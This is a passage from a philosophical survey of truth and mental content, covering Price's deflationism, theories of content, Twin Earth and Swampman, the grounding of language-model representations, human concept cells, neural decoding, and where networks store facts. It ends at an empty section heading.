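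Rorty objected that the Mo'ans are impossible, because creatures who never tried to correct one another would not be making assertions at all. Price thinks this helps him, because if assertion can't exist without the norm of truth, the norm makes an enormous practical difference. He seems right. But his account explains why people treat disagreement as a fault, and doesn't explain what makes one of the two speakers right about the bridge. A deflationist would say only that the speaker who called it safe is right if the bridge is safe.

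### The 2026 reconsideration

The 2026 paper also contains the first printed version of "Location, Location, Location", Price's 1999 presidential address to Australian philosophers. The lecture is about how concepts depend on accidental features of those who have them. People say "That's red" when their visual systems are in certain states, but they are not talking about their visual systems. If human eyes had been different, people might have lacked the concept of red. An externalist could answer that creatures with different eyes and concepts might still refer to the same things, so the accidents of human biology matter little. Price replied that the externalist assumes there are determinate facts about reference, which Price had called into question.

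He asks whether Donald Davidson's externalism threatens that reply. In what Davidson called triangulation, two people each respond to something in their surroundings and notice each other's responses. Lines traced from each person toward the stimulus cross at a common cause, which helps give their words and thoughts their content. Because causes lie outside language, triangulation may seem to connect words to things without a prior notion of reference.

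Price gives two reasons why it is not. First, the two people must already respond alike, so they triangulate on the world as it appears to creatures with their senses. Davidson himself wrote that people could not learn words from creatures very unlike themselves. Second, Davidson's externalism is primarily social, in that what someone thinks depends on her dealings with other thinkers and not only on what causes her responses. Neither point seems decisive against a more ordinary externalist. Similar eyesight may explain how two people both pick out a tomato, but they have still picked out the tomato itself.

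Price accepts Davidson's view that nobody can define truth in simpler terms, though we can trace its connections with belief, desire and action. He asks instead what early speakers had to start doing to have a norm of truth. He answers that they began to praise those who agreed with them and criticise those who did not. They already used praise and blame for other purposes, and only had to extend them to agreement and disagreement.

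### Replies from the other side

Defenders of substantial truth say that it explains success. If two hikers want to reach the same hut, the one with a true belief about where it is usually gets there. The deflationist can explain this without the word "true". The hiker believed that the hut was to the north, and it was to the north, so she walked north and found it. On this view, we need "true" only to generalize about all hikers. This is a good answer, but it assumes that the hiker has a belief about the hut. Something must connect a state of her brain with the hut so that the state sends her north when the hut is north, and defenders of substantial reference will say that this connection is reference.

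Price accepts that such connections exist. He calls a state an e-representation if its function is to vary with something in the environment, as the pointer of Jackson's fuel gauge does. An i-representation counts as a representation because of its place in a network of other items, for example because of what one can infer from it. He thinks neither notion amounts to reference as philosophers have usually understood it, and that there may be no single relation to the world that fits all the words of human language.

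Legg and Giladi think the division is too sharp. They ask what Price would say about "two electrons". Physicists connect "electron" with the world through detectors, while "two" seems to get its role from arithmetic. But "Two electrons hit the screen" is true or false as a whole, and Price recommends keeping the two kinds of representation separate. Legg and Giladi conclude that he has a dualist metaphysics of his own, although he claims to do without metaphysics. They also complain that his view of general terms undermines its own claim to be objectively correct. The electron example is the more troubling objection, because any account of language has to explain how the parts of a sentence work together.

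Other philosophers have moved towards a middle position. Some who hold that truth is correspondence with the facts no longer insist that reference must reduce to causal or other non-semantic relations. From the opposite direction, Salis (2025) proposes in *Model-Based Semantics* that theorists can keep building formal models of meaning without treating them as an account of what meaning consists in.

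Even if the deflationists are right, there is still much to learn about any system that uses the word "true". Price describes a use-condition as what typically or properly goes on in a speaker when she makes a certain kind of utterance. For "true", this would include whatever leads her to move from "Snow is white" to "'Snow is white' is true", to endorse all of a witness's statements at once, and to take back the word when she learns that she was wrong. An experimenter could use interventions to find the internal states that guide a language model's use of "true". Those states would be at work when the model wrongly calls "Paris is in Italy" true as well as when it answers correctly, so a state that guides the word need not vary with whether the sentence is true.

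## Content and whether it lies inside the system

The hiker who walked north to the hut believed it was there. A theory of content explains why a belief like hers is about the hut and not a barn in the next valley. Williams and colleagues similarly ask what makes a vector or direction in a network's activation space represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

We can test the main theories on an example. Anna has a brain state, D, that becomes active when she sees a dog. It leads her to think "there's a dog" and to reach into her pocket for a biscuit. At dusk, the foxes near her house activate D too. When Anna sees one and reaches for a biscuit, she seems to have made a mistake. A theory of content should explain why D means "dog", and why it still means "dog" when a fox activates it.

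### Causes and information

Perhaps D represents dogs because dogs cause it, much as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke. Fred Dretske made this idea precise in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). By his definition, a signal carries the information that a dog is present only if the probability of a dog, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is 1.

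Suppose that when D is active, the probability of a dog is 0.95 and the probability of a fox at dusk is 0.05. D then doesn't carry the information that a dog is present. But the probability of a dog or a fox at dusk is 1, so D does carry the information that one or the other is present. If this is D's content, Anna is right whenever D is active, even when the animal is a fox. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Any further cause of error becomes another of the things D represents, so no state could ever be wrong. Landau and Keren describe a related difficulty. The causal path to D includes the dog, the light it reflects and the image on Anna's retina, and causation alone does not single out the dog as what D represents.

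Dretske answered that D gets its content while Anna is learning. Her parents point out dogs in good light, D comes to carry the information that a dog is present, and after that it can be active when no dog is there. Fodor objected that a fox at dusk would also have activated D during the lessons if one had appeared. If so, D never carried the specific information that a dog was present.

Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence. Foxes activate D only because Anna mistakes them for dogs. If dogs stopped activating D, foxes would stop too, but if Anna learned to recognise foxes at dusk, dogs would still activate it. The link with foxes depends on the link with dogs and not the other way round, so D means "dog". The test works well for Anna, but less well for a simple detector that responds to any silhouette with pointed ears and a tail. Dogs and foxes would both activate the detector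 because they have that silhouette, and neither link would depend on the other, so by Fodor's test the detector would represent the silhouette. He could reply that Anna also recognises dogs by their bark, or when someone mentions one, so the silhouette alone doesn't explain all her responses.

### Selection and function

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed teleosemantics in the 1980s, borrowing the idea of a function from biology. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, which is why hearts still exist. On teleosemantic theories, a state's content similarly depends on what it was selected to do. Millikan focuses on whatever uses the state, and asks which condition had to hold for that use to succeed in the normal way.

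Learning can select states, as evolution does. Suppose Anna's brain retained D in childhood because it helped her deal with dogs, not foxes. When a fox activates D, the state fails to do what it was selected for, as a heart does when it stops pumping. A state can even be wrong most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a false alarm about a predator does an animal little harm, while a missed predator may kill it. Selection can therefore favour a detector that is right only one time in twenty, and the detector still represents predators.

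However, a selection history may fit more than one content. Every dog that helped to establish D was also an animal that likes biscuits. If the content is "animal that likes biscuits", D is also correct about a fox that likes biscuits. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That is reasonable if the question is whether D has any content at all, but it is less helpful to a researcher deciding whether to label a direction in a network "dog" or "pet".

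### Structure and role

A map represents a city partly because distances on the paper correspond to distances on the ground. Robert Cummins, and later Nicholas Shea, used this kind of correspondence to explain mental content. A set of states corresponds to a set of things if there is a mapping f such that whenever states a and b stand in relation R, the things f(a) and f(b) stand in relation S.

D has no such structure by itself, so the theory has to consider it together with other states. Suppose Anna also has a state W for wolves and a state C for cats, and D is more like W than like C. This matches the similarities among the animals, since dogs are more like wolves than like cats. Cummins explains error by separating what a state represents from what someone applies it to. When Anna mistakenly applies D to a fox, D keeps its content, and the error is in how she applies it.

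Structural correspondences are too easy to find. Violins are more like violas than like drums, so the same three states correspond equally well to three musical instruments. Shea therefore counts only correspondences that a system exploits in tasks it has the function of performing. If Anna relies on the similarity between D and W to guess that wolves, like dogs, eat meat, then the correspondence with animals, but not the one with instruments, helps explain her success.

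Early studies found correspondences of this kind in language models. The first version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues in which the models' vectors for colour words had a structure similar to that of a standard map of perceived colour. In 2022, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour words paired with their numerical codes, and it then produced suitable codes for other colour words. Both results are good evidence of structure, but the result from Abdou and colleagues does not show that the models use it.

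Some apparent correspondences may be accidental. Landau and Keren discuss the hypothesis that large models develop increasingly similar internal structures because they all approximate the same reality. Its supporters check whether pairs of inputs with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in another. But Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that chance correlations increase as models grow. When they corrected for this, many reported similarities disappeared, though some local ones remained.

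Conceptual role theories, which Ned Block and others defended, instead explain a state's content by the part it plays in reasoning. When D is active, Anna infers that an animal is present, that it may bark and that it might like a biscuit. Such theories work best for words like "and". Someone who infers "A and B" from A and B, and infers each of them from "A and B", presumably grasps everything the word means. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this for logical words, but not for words like "dog", because indefinitely many networks of inferences are coherent and something must pick out the one that fits our world.

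Error is also hard to explain by conceptual role alone. Anna's habit of activating D when she sees a fox at dusk is part of D's role, so the theory needs a reason to call it a mistake. The theory also can't count every inference towards content, because then Anna's idea of a dog would change when she learned that chocolate is poisonous to dogs. Block himself combined conceptual role with a second component that relates the state to the world. This allows D to be right or wrong, but it also means that Anna's inferences alone no longer determine D's content.

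### Twin Earth and arthritis

Hilary Putnam argued in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) that facts inside a speaker do not settle what her words mean. Jackson's Fred moved between Earth and Twin Earth, but Putnam's original characters stay at home. Oscar lives on Earth in 1750, before anyone knows the chemistry of water. His double lives on Twin Earth, where the lakes contain XYZ. The argument is as follows:

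1. Oscar and his double are alike in every internal respect.
2. Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O, and his double's word "water" refers to XYZ.
3. Words that differ in what they refer to differ in meaning.
4. So Oscar and his double mean different things by "water".
5. So a speaker's internal state does not settle what her words mean.

Strictly, the first premise is false, because human bodies contain a lot of water. But the argument works just as well with a substance the body doesn't contain. The second premise is more controversial. One could hold that in 1750 "water" meant any watery liquid, so both men's words covered both substances. Putnam thought that speakers used the word for whatever was the same kind of liquid as their local samples, even if they could not say what kind that was. One can also dispute the third premise, because two people who say "I" refer to different people,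 yet the word has the same meaning for both in at least one sense.

The argument is about words, but it extends to thoughts. Oscar's belief that the lake is full of water is true only if the lake is full of H2O.

Tyler Burge reached a similar conclusion in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979) without needing a second planet:

1. A patient has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis and tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so he has a false belief about arthritis.
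2. We can imagine the same patient, with the same body and the same physical history, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for similar ailments outside the joints.
3. There, his words express a true belief about that wider group of ailments, and he has no beliefs about arthritis.
4. The patient is internally the same in both cases, so the content of his belief depends partly on how other people use the word.

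A critic might object that the patient never fully had the concept of arthritis and was really mistaken about the word. Burge can reply that such patients usually accept the doctor's correction and don't insist that they meant something else. If people can express thoughts with words they only half understand, Burge's argument applies to far more of our vocabulary than Putnam's example does.

The conclusion of both arguments is that content does not supervene on what is inside a system, meaning that two systems can be alike in every internal respect and still differ in content. Internal states can still contribute to content, and some changes in the surroundings may leave it unchanged. Oscar's thought can also be inside him even though its content depends on the water around him, just as sunburn is on the skin even though the sun causes it.

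If engineers on the two planets trained identical networks on texts written before 1750 that matched letter for letter, using the same random numbers and the same procedure, the two models would have the same weights and the same activations on every input. Yet an externalist can hold that a state in one model represents H2O while the corresponding state in the other represents XYZ. A probe's score depends only on the activation, so no probe can detect this difference. Interventions can't detect it either, because the same change would have the same effect in both models.

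An internalist can reply that Oscar and his double share a narrow content, which depends only on what is inside them. Both men reach for a glass when they are thirsty, and a natural explanation appeals to something they have in common. Fodor proposed in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a narrow content is a function from surroundings to ordinary content. For the state the two men share, the function gives H2O for Earth and XYZ for Twin Earth. Jackson has a similar idea of what a speaker can grasp about "water" without knowing any chemistry.

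This reply plausibly describes what the two men share, and an engineer could use what the two models share to predict what both will write. But narrow content isn't true or false until someone specifies the environment, so it's doubtful that it should be called "content". We also can't work out the function without a theory of what the state would represent in each environment, so we still need a theory of ordinary content.

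### Swampman and identical weights

Donald Davidson described a more extreme duplicate in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and appears to recognise his friends. Davidson thought it could not recognise anyone, because it had never met anyone, and that it could not mean what he did by "house".

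Teleosemantics gives the same answer, but its reason is that nothing ever selected Swampman's states for anything. Many people find this hard to believe of something that talks and behaves exactly like a person. Papineau replied that teleosemantics is a theory of what content actually is, like the discovery that water is H2O, so it doesn't have to match our reactions to imaginary cases. Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first but, as Landau and Keren explain, thinks it could soon acquire some by interacting with its surroundings and learning from the results.

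Coelho Mollo and Millière construct a version for language models. Engineers train a model, M1, in the ordinary way. A second model, M2, has not been trained on any data, but its random starting weights happen to be the same as M1's final weights, so the two models give the same answers to every question. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that M1's states can have content and M2's have none, because M2 has no history that would make some of its outputs successes and others failures.

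A downloaded copy of M1 differs from M2 because the copy's weights result from M1's training. M2 could also acquire content quickly if engineers fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular purpose). Oddly, if M2 already gives nearly all the answers the engineers prefer, fine-tuning may barely change its weights, yet some of its states will go from having no content to having some. Someone who thinks content should explain what a system does will find this hard to accept. A teleosemanticist can answer that the system's history explains why it has these states at all.

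### The vector grounding problem

Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything apart from what people read into them. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same question about the vectors in a language model and call it the vector grounding problem. A thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller suggests that the vectors mean nothing. In it, an octopus taps an underwater cable between two castaways and learns the statistical patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate them. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to have meaning only for the people who read them.

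A common answer is that a model needs senses or a body. In the first version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect the word "dog" with barking and with the sight of fur. But these would be connections between one recording and another, and the network would have no more direct contact with dogs than a text model has. What matters, they argue, is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about. Their argument can be set out like this:

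1. An internal state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training has selected it for carrying that information.
2. People's dealings with the world shape what they write, so a model trained on text can have states that carry information about the world.
3. Fine-tuning for accuracy favours states that help the model give true answers.
4. Whether an answer is true usually depends on the world and not only on patterns in text.
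5. So fine-tuning can select states for carrying information about the world.
6. So some of a fine-tuned model's states represent things in the world, and the outputs that those states help to produce are about those things too.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) notes that the first condition doesn't require direct causal contact. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. The paper treats a language model as one more link in this kind of causal chain.

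Carrying information is the easier condition to meet, because every effect carries some information about its causes. For the selection condition, they imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one. If one answer gives Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other gives Sydney, training makes the first more likely and strengthens whatever states help the model get such questions right. A model that sometimes invents facts can still meet this condition, because a state can have a function without always performing it.

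The third step is open to doubt because judges can prefer only what they believe to be accurate, so if they share a misconception, training will reinforce it. Training therefore arguably selects for states that track what judges accept, which is the disjunction problem again. One possible reply is that judges are supposed to reward accuracy, so approving a falsehood is a failure of the process. But it is not obvious whether the function comes from that purpose or from the answers that actually earned approval, and the two will differ wherever the judges are reliably wrong.

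They claim less for models trained only to predict text. Such a model succeeds by producing the right next token, whether or not the text is true. Still, each situation can be described in many ways, so a model may predict better if it represents the situation than if it memorises sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. In 2023, researchers found directions in its activations that indicate whether a square is empty, belongs to the current player or belongs to the opponent. When they edited the activations to change a square from one player to the other, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The rules of Othello determine which moves can come next, but ordinary text has few rules as strict. The authors therefore think that prediction alone grounds states only in limited domains.

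This leads to a variant of the duplicate case. M1 receives the full training, including fine-tuning, while M2 is trained only to predict text and by coincidence ends up with the same weights. Any states in M1 that get their content from fine-tuning have no content in M2, even though the two models operate identically. Jumbly Grindrod's 2024 objection has some force here. He finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure, which is not what makes language models impressive, should determine whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate matters, since simple organisms have states with content and a complex machine might have none. This answers Grindrod's objection, but the variant remains just as strange.

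*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that it is such evidence. Neurons that detect edges represent edges without understanding them. But this makes their conclusion modest, and Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on their 2026 summary, asks how a language model then differs from an ordinary industrial controller, which people also tune until it behaves successfully. A teleosemanticist could reply that the controller also represents something, such as temperature, and that the difference is one of complexity. Another commenter objects that no causal description can capture meaning, but this applies to every attempt to locate content in the physical world, not to this account in particular. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*,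 agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem is still unsolved.

On this account, a camera or a robot's body makes no difference unless the model is trained in the right way. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, probably lacks grounded states on this view, because its training rewards only the match. Issuing commands to a robot doesn't help ground a language model's states unless the model is trained on the results. Recent robot models learn from whether their actions succeed, so there is a more direct case that their states represent the objects they handle.

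### What activations alone can settle

How much an experimenter can learn about content by looking inside a network depends on which theory of content is right. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) sorts positions by four distinctions, including whether they trace a model's reference to internal or external causes and whether they treat chatbots trained on feedback differently from other language models. These distinctions allow 16 combinations, but Søgaard finds that people have defended only five.

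| Theory | Facts needed from outside the network | Must two networks with the same weights share content? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske's early theory | What the state carried information about during learning | No |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | What would activate the state, and which links depend on which | No, if their surroundings differ |
| Teleosemantics | What training selected the state for | No |
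| Structural correspondence alone | None about training, but the structure fits many sets of things | Yes |
| Exploited correspondence (Shea) | Which tasks the system has the function of performing | No |
| Conceptual role alone | None | Yes |
| Narrow content | None, until someone asks what the state refers to | Yes |

Even where the table lists no outside facts as necessary, a single activation is not enough to identify content. An experimenter would need activations from many inputs to find a structure, and the weights or a series of interventions to find out how one state leads to another. Interpretationists ascribe content to a whole system based on its behaviour, so they would not expect to read it from one state.

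A probe's labels bring in facts from outside the network, which can make the probe seem to find content in the activations alone. Suppose researchers train a probe for "dog" on a vision network, using daylight photographs that people have labelled. If the probe also scores highly on foxes at dusk, the activations don't show whether the network has mistaken a fox for a dog or has correctly detected something that the two animals share. On a teleosemantic theory, the researchers would have to find out what the network's training rewarded. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a network might track features of the world that people have no word for, so the answer may not match any human category.

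## Which parts of brains and networks carry content

Anna's state D could be one neuron firing, a pattern across millions of neurons, or something about how those neurons connect. Theories of content mostly leave this open, because a theory can explain why D means "dog" without saying what D is made of. In a language model, the vehicle of the content "Paris" might similarly be a single unit (an artificial neuron), a pattern of activity across a whole layer, a direction in activation space, a region of that space, or some of the weights.

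It also matters whether the information is in use or only stored. A woman who knows that Paris is in France still knows it when she is asleep. Her brain presumably stores the fact in the strengths of the connections between neurons, and some pattern of firing makes it active when somebody asks her. Similarly, a language model processing a soup recipe still has weights from which it could work out where the Eiffel Tower is, but its activations may contain nothing about Paris. Finding where information is active doesn't necessarily show where it is stored.

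### Concept cells

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find out where the seizures begin, which gives researchers a rare chance to record single human neurons. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight such patients, with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In a first session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of people, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, they saw three to eight different pictures of whatever had made a neuron respond, and each picture appeared six times, for one second each time. They only had to press a key to indicate whether the picture contained a face.

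Over 21 sessions the team recorded 993 units, where a unit is one neuron or a few neurons whose signals the electrode couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded to an average of 2.8 per cent of the pictures. In *Latency and Selectivity of Single Neurons Indicate Hierarchical Processing*, Mormann, Kornblith and colleagues (2008) later found a similar proportion of selective neurons in a larger sample, 398 out of 3,278.

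Of the 132 units, 51 responded to a particular person, building, animal or object across quite different pictures. One unit fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and hardly at all for the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired for pictures of Halle Berry, including a drawing and pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and for her printed name. A third responded to the Sydney Opera House and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House, so its response apparently depended on what the patient took the building to be. In later recordings, which *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes, a neuron fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for Whoopi Goldberg.

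Researchers call such neurons concept cells, which suggests that a single cell carries a concept. Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied that they had found neurons that each stand for one thing. Some of their units responded to two different people. They could also test only a tiny fraction of what a patient might recognise, so if each neuron responded to just one thing, they would have been very unlikely to find that thing in a half-hour session.

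Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated how selective the neurons are, using 1,425 units from 34 sessions and assuming that neurons respond independently. Under their stricter criterion for a response, they estimated that a neuron responds to about 0.54 per cent of stimuli. The medial temporal lobes contain roughly a billion neurons, so a picture of Aniston would activate around 5 million of them. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 of them. The true numbers may be lower, because electrodes miss neurons that stay silent and the patients saw mostly familiar things.

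An experimenter may still need only two or three neurons to identify Aniston as the person in a picture. Suppose a patient recognises 20,000 things and a neuron responds to 0.54 per cent of them, or 108. If Aniston is one of the 108, the neuron's firing leaves 107 other candidates. On average, only 0.6 of those would also activate a second neuron that responds to Aniston. For the brain, the whole group of neurons that she activates is a more natural candidate for the vehicle, and each of those neurons also belongs to many other groups.

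A commentary on Barwich's *The Value of Failure in Science* disputes this, arguing that concept cells are "grandmother cells", the traditional term for neurons that each represent one thing. On this argument, if we can assign a meaning to a single cell's activity, the cell can't belong to a population code, because only the whole pattern has meaning in such a code. This definition seems too strict, since a cell that cuts 20,000 possibilities to 108 carries a lot of information even though it does not identify anyone on its own.

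Vehicles of content may also differ between brain regions and between kinds of content. Rolls and Tovee (1995) found that neurons in the temporal cortex of monkeys represent faces in a distributed way, and Waydo and colleagues put the corresponding figure there at about 33 per cent, compared with their own 0.54 per cent. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) examined 721 neurons from 24 people and found that groups of them jointly encoded five broad visual categories, so codes for categories may be less sparse than codes for individual people.

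Concept cells seem to leave out much of what a person remembers. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, had nine patients learn pairs of short stories about the same person or place. In one story, the patient runs into Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. Of 737 units, 33 responded to one of the people or places, and only one of the 33 responded differently in the two stories. A decoder that used all the recorded neurons identified the person or place in 84 per cent of trials but identified the story in only 46 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Yet the patients soon learned to recall the right story, so something in their brains must have differed between the two. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, suggest that concept cells provide an outline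 of an experience and point to details stored in the neocortex.

Recordings during recall help to separate stored content from active content. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients who learned a picture story in the evening. Of these units, 314 responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those also responded to the written name of what it showed. In the hippocampus and amygdala, these 86 cells fired more while a patient was recalling the cells' preferred item, so the content was active in the five seconds before the item's picture appeared.

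The same cells had responded to the same pictures before the patients saw the story, so something must have kept each cell ready to respond during the hours when its preferred item was out of view. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021) found that concept neurons could resume firing after falling completely silent. Firing plausibly carries the active content in these experiments, but it can't store the content while the cells are silent. Connections between neurons are the obvious candidate for storage, though the electrodes did not measure them.

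### Why decoding a pattern does not show that the brain uses it

Brain-imaging studies often use classifiers to work out what someone is seeing from a pattern of activity, much as a probe reads a property from a network's activations. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise an assumption behind many of these studies, which they call the decoder's dictum. According to the dictum, if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They reconstruct the reasoning roughly like this:

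1. If a classifier can tell two experimental conditions apart, the activity carries information about the conditions.
2. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, there must be a way to decode it from that pattern.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a form the brain can use.
4. A linear classifier adds up weighted inputs, roughly as a neuron does, so the brain can use whatever the classifier can read.
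5. So what a linear classifier decodes is probably what the pattern represents.

The fourth step is the weak point. Researchers already distrust more powerful, non-linear classifiers because they can extract information that no part of the brain could use. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers have the same fault to a lesser degree, since they will use almost any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

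Relying on a classifier's accuracy alone can lead researchers to look for a representation in the wrong part of the brain. The visual cortex is a good example because neuroscientists already know a lot about it. Area V5 specialises in motion, and most of its cells respond to the direction in which something moves. In the primary visual cortex, V1, fewer than half the cells are sensitive to motion. But in one imaging study, a classifier identified motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and only 65 per cent from V5.

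Failure to decode information is no more reliable as evidence that the information is absent. In macaques, single-neuron recordings show that certain areas strongly represent face identity, yet a classifier could not recover it from brain scans of the same areas. The decoder in Rey's experiment may similarly have missed information about the stories, or the electrodes may not have reached the neurons that carried it.

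Decoding can also succeed when the experimenter is wrong about the format of the representation. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded binary representations of numbers from their decimal features. Decimal 6 and binary 110 stand for the same number, but no digit in one corresponds to a digit in the other. The decoder worked because the two systems map onto each other systematically, so its success did not show which system was in use.

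A link with behaviour is better evidence. In another experiment that Ritchie and colleagues discuss, people judged the shapes of objects while a scanner recorded their brain activity. A classifier could identify the category of shape from activity in either of two visual areas, but only its success with the lateral occipital cortex depended on whether the person had answered correctly, so the information there is more likely to have guided the answer. Ritchie and colleagues still don't think this is enough, because activity in an early area may correlate with behaviour only by affecting a later area, which puts the information into a usable form.

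Neural networks are easier to study than brains because an experimenter can change any activation and rerun the same input. But a probe alone, even one that separates true from false statements, is open to the same objection as a brain decoder.

### Positions and clusters in activation space

In the 1980s, Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position or region in a space whose axes are the activity levels of neurons. In a space for colours, for instance, orange would lie between red and yellow. On this view, which he called state-space semantics, patterns of activity carry content, and similar patterns have similar contents.

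Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that Churchland's theory gives no account of when two people share a concept. Suppose one network has two hidden units (units between the input and the output) and another has three. Positions in the first lie on a plane and those in the second in a three-dimensional space, so the two networks have no positions in common. Churchland might match up the axes by what they represent, such as brightness. But then he needs an account of what the axes represent, the kind of account his theory was supposed to provide.

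Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell offered a way to compare such networks in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000). They give both networks the same inputs, measure the distance between every pair of activations within each network, and correlate the two sets of distances. In an invented example, network A has two hidden units and produces (0, 0) for a dog, (1, 0) for a wolf and (0, 3) for a cat. Network B has three hidden units and produces (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 3) and (7, 1, 1) for the same animals.

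| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 1 | 2 |
| Dog and cat | 3 | 6 |
| Wolf and cat | 3.2 | 6.3 |

Each distance in B is twice the corresponding distance in A, so the correlation is 1, although the networks have different numbers of units. Laakso and Cottrell trained real networks to classify colours and found that those with different input encodings and different numbers of hidden units ended up with similar arrangements. Churchland used the result in 1998 to answer Fodor and Lepore, who had already argued that a notion of similar content depends on some notion of identical content. His answer did not persuade them.

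The measure solves the problem of comparing vehicles across networks. It does less to show that two networks have the same content, because the experimenter matches the points by giving both networks the same dogs, wolves and cats. Without these shared inputs, the same distances could equally well represent three musical instruments.

Nicholas Shea gave a different reason for looking at regions of the space in "Content and its Vehicles in Connectionist Systems" (2007). He argued that in some networks the vehicles of content are clusters of activations in a hidden layer. Suppose the dogs in the training set produce activations of (5, 1), (6, 1) and (5, 2), and a new dog produces (6, 2). The network classifies the new dog correctly because training grouped the dogs together and the new activation falls within the group. The history of the exact pattern (6, 2) can't explain this, since the network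 has never produced it before. Shea concluded that we need to treat the cluster as the vehicle to explain how the network generalises.

People who study language models more often look for directions than for clusters. A cluster suits an all-or-nothing category, while a direction can also represent degrees, because an activation can lie more or less far along it. Networks may use both. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers, including Shea, debated how to identify the vehicles in neural networks well before interpretability researchers began arguing about whether networks represent features as directions.

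### Where a network stores a fact

Directions and clusters are candidates for active information. Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find out where a model stores individual facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the work that produced the Eiffel Tower edit. To choose a place to edit, they developed a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenters save all its activations.
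2. They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. They keep the noise but restore one activation, at a single layer and token, to its saved value. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation probably carries something the model needs for the answer.

Among the multilayer perceptrons, those in the middle layers had the largest effect, at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues concluded that the weights of these perceptrons store the association between the Space Needle and Seattle, and edited those weights. But the tracing had tested activations, so they needed a further assumption to conclude where the model stores the fact.

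Peter Hase and colleagues tested that assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing the layers with the largest tracing effects should work best, but it didn't. Some layers were much better places to edit than others, but after accounting for the choice of layer, the tracing effect for a given fact was almost no help in predicting whether the edit would succeed. Only one of the several variants of the editing task they tried showed even a weak relationship between tracing effects and editing success.

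This may happen because all the layers add to the same residual stream. Suppose, as a great simplification, that layer 15 adds 4 to the score for "Seattle" and no other layer affects the choice of city. If an engineer edits the weights in layer 5 so that they add 6 to the score for "Rome", the model will answer "Rome", even though layer 5 never stored the fact and the weights that did are still intact. So the Eiffel Tower edit is good evidence that the edited weights can control the answer, but weaker evidence that they stored the original fact.

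More recent work has mostly studied how to remove a fact, which is a harder test than changing one answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Phillip Guo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the parts of a model that look up a fact about a subject from the parts that turn the result into an answer. Confining changes to the lookup parts made them hold up better across different ways of asking and made it harder to retrain the model to give the old answer. This suggests that location matters, at least for lasting changes. But *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports controlled tests of methods that alter only selected weights, and found no strictly fixed set of weights that had to change. The two results are compatible if a model uses certain weights to retrieve a fact but an engineer can disrupt the retrieval at several points. In that case, the place where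 a fact is stored may differ from the place to intervene to remove it.

### Why the location may not be unique

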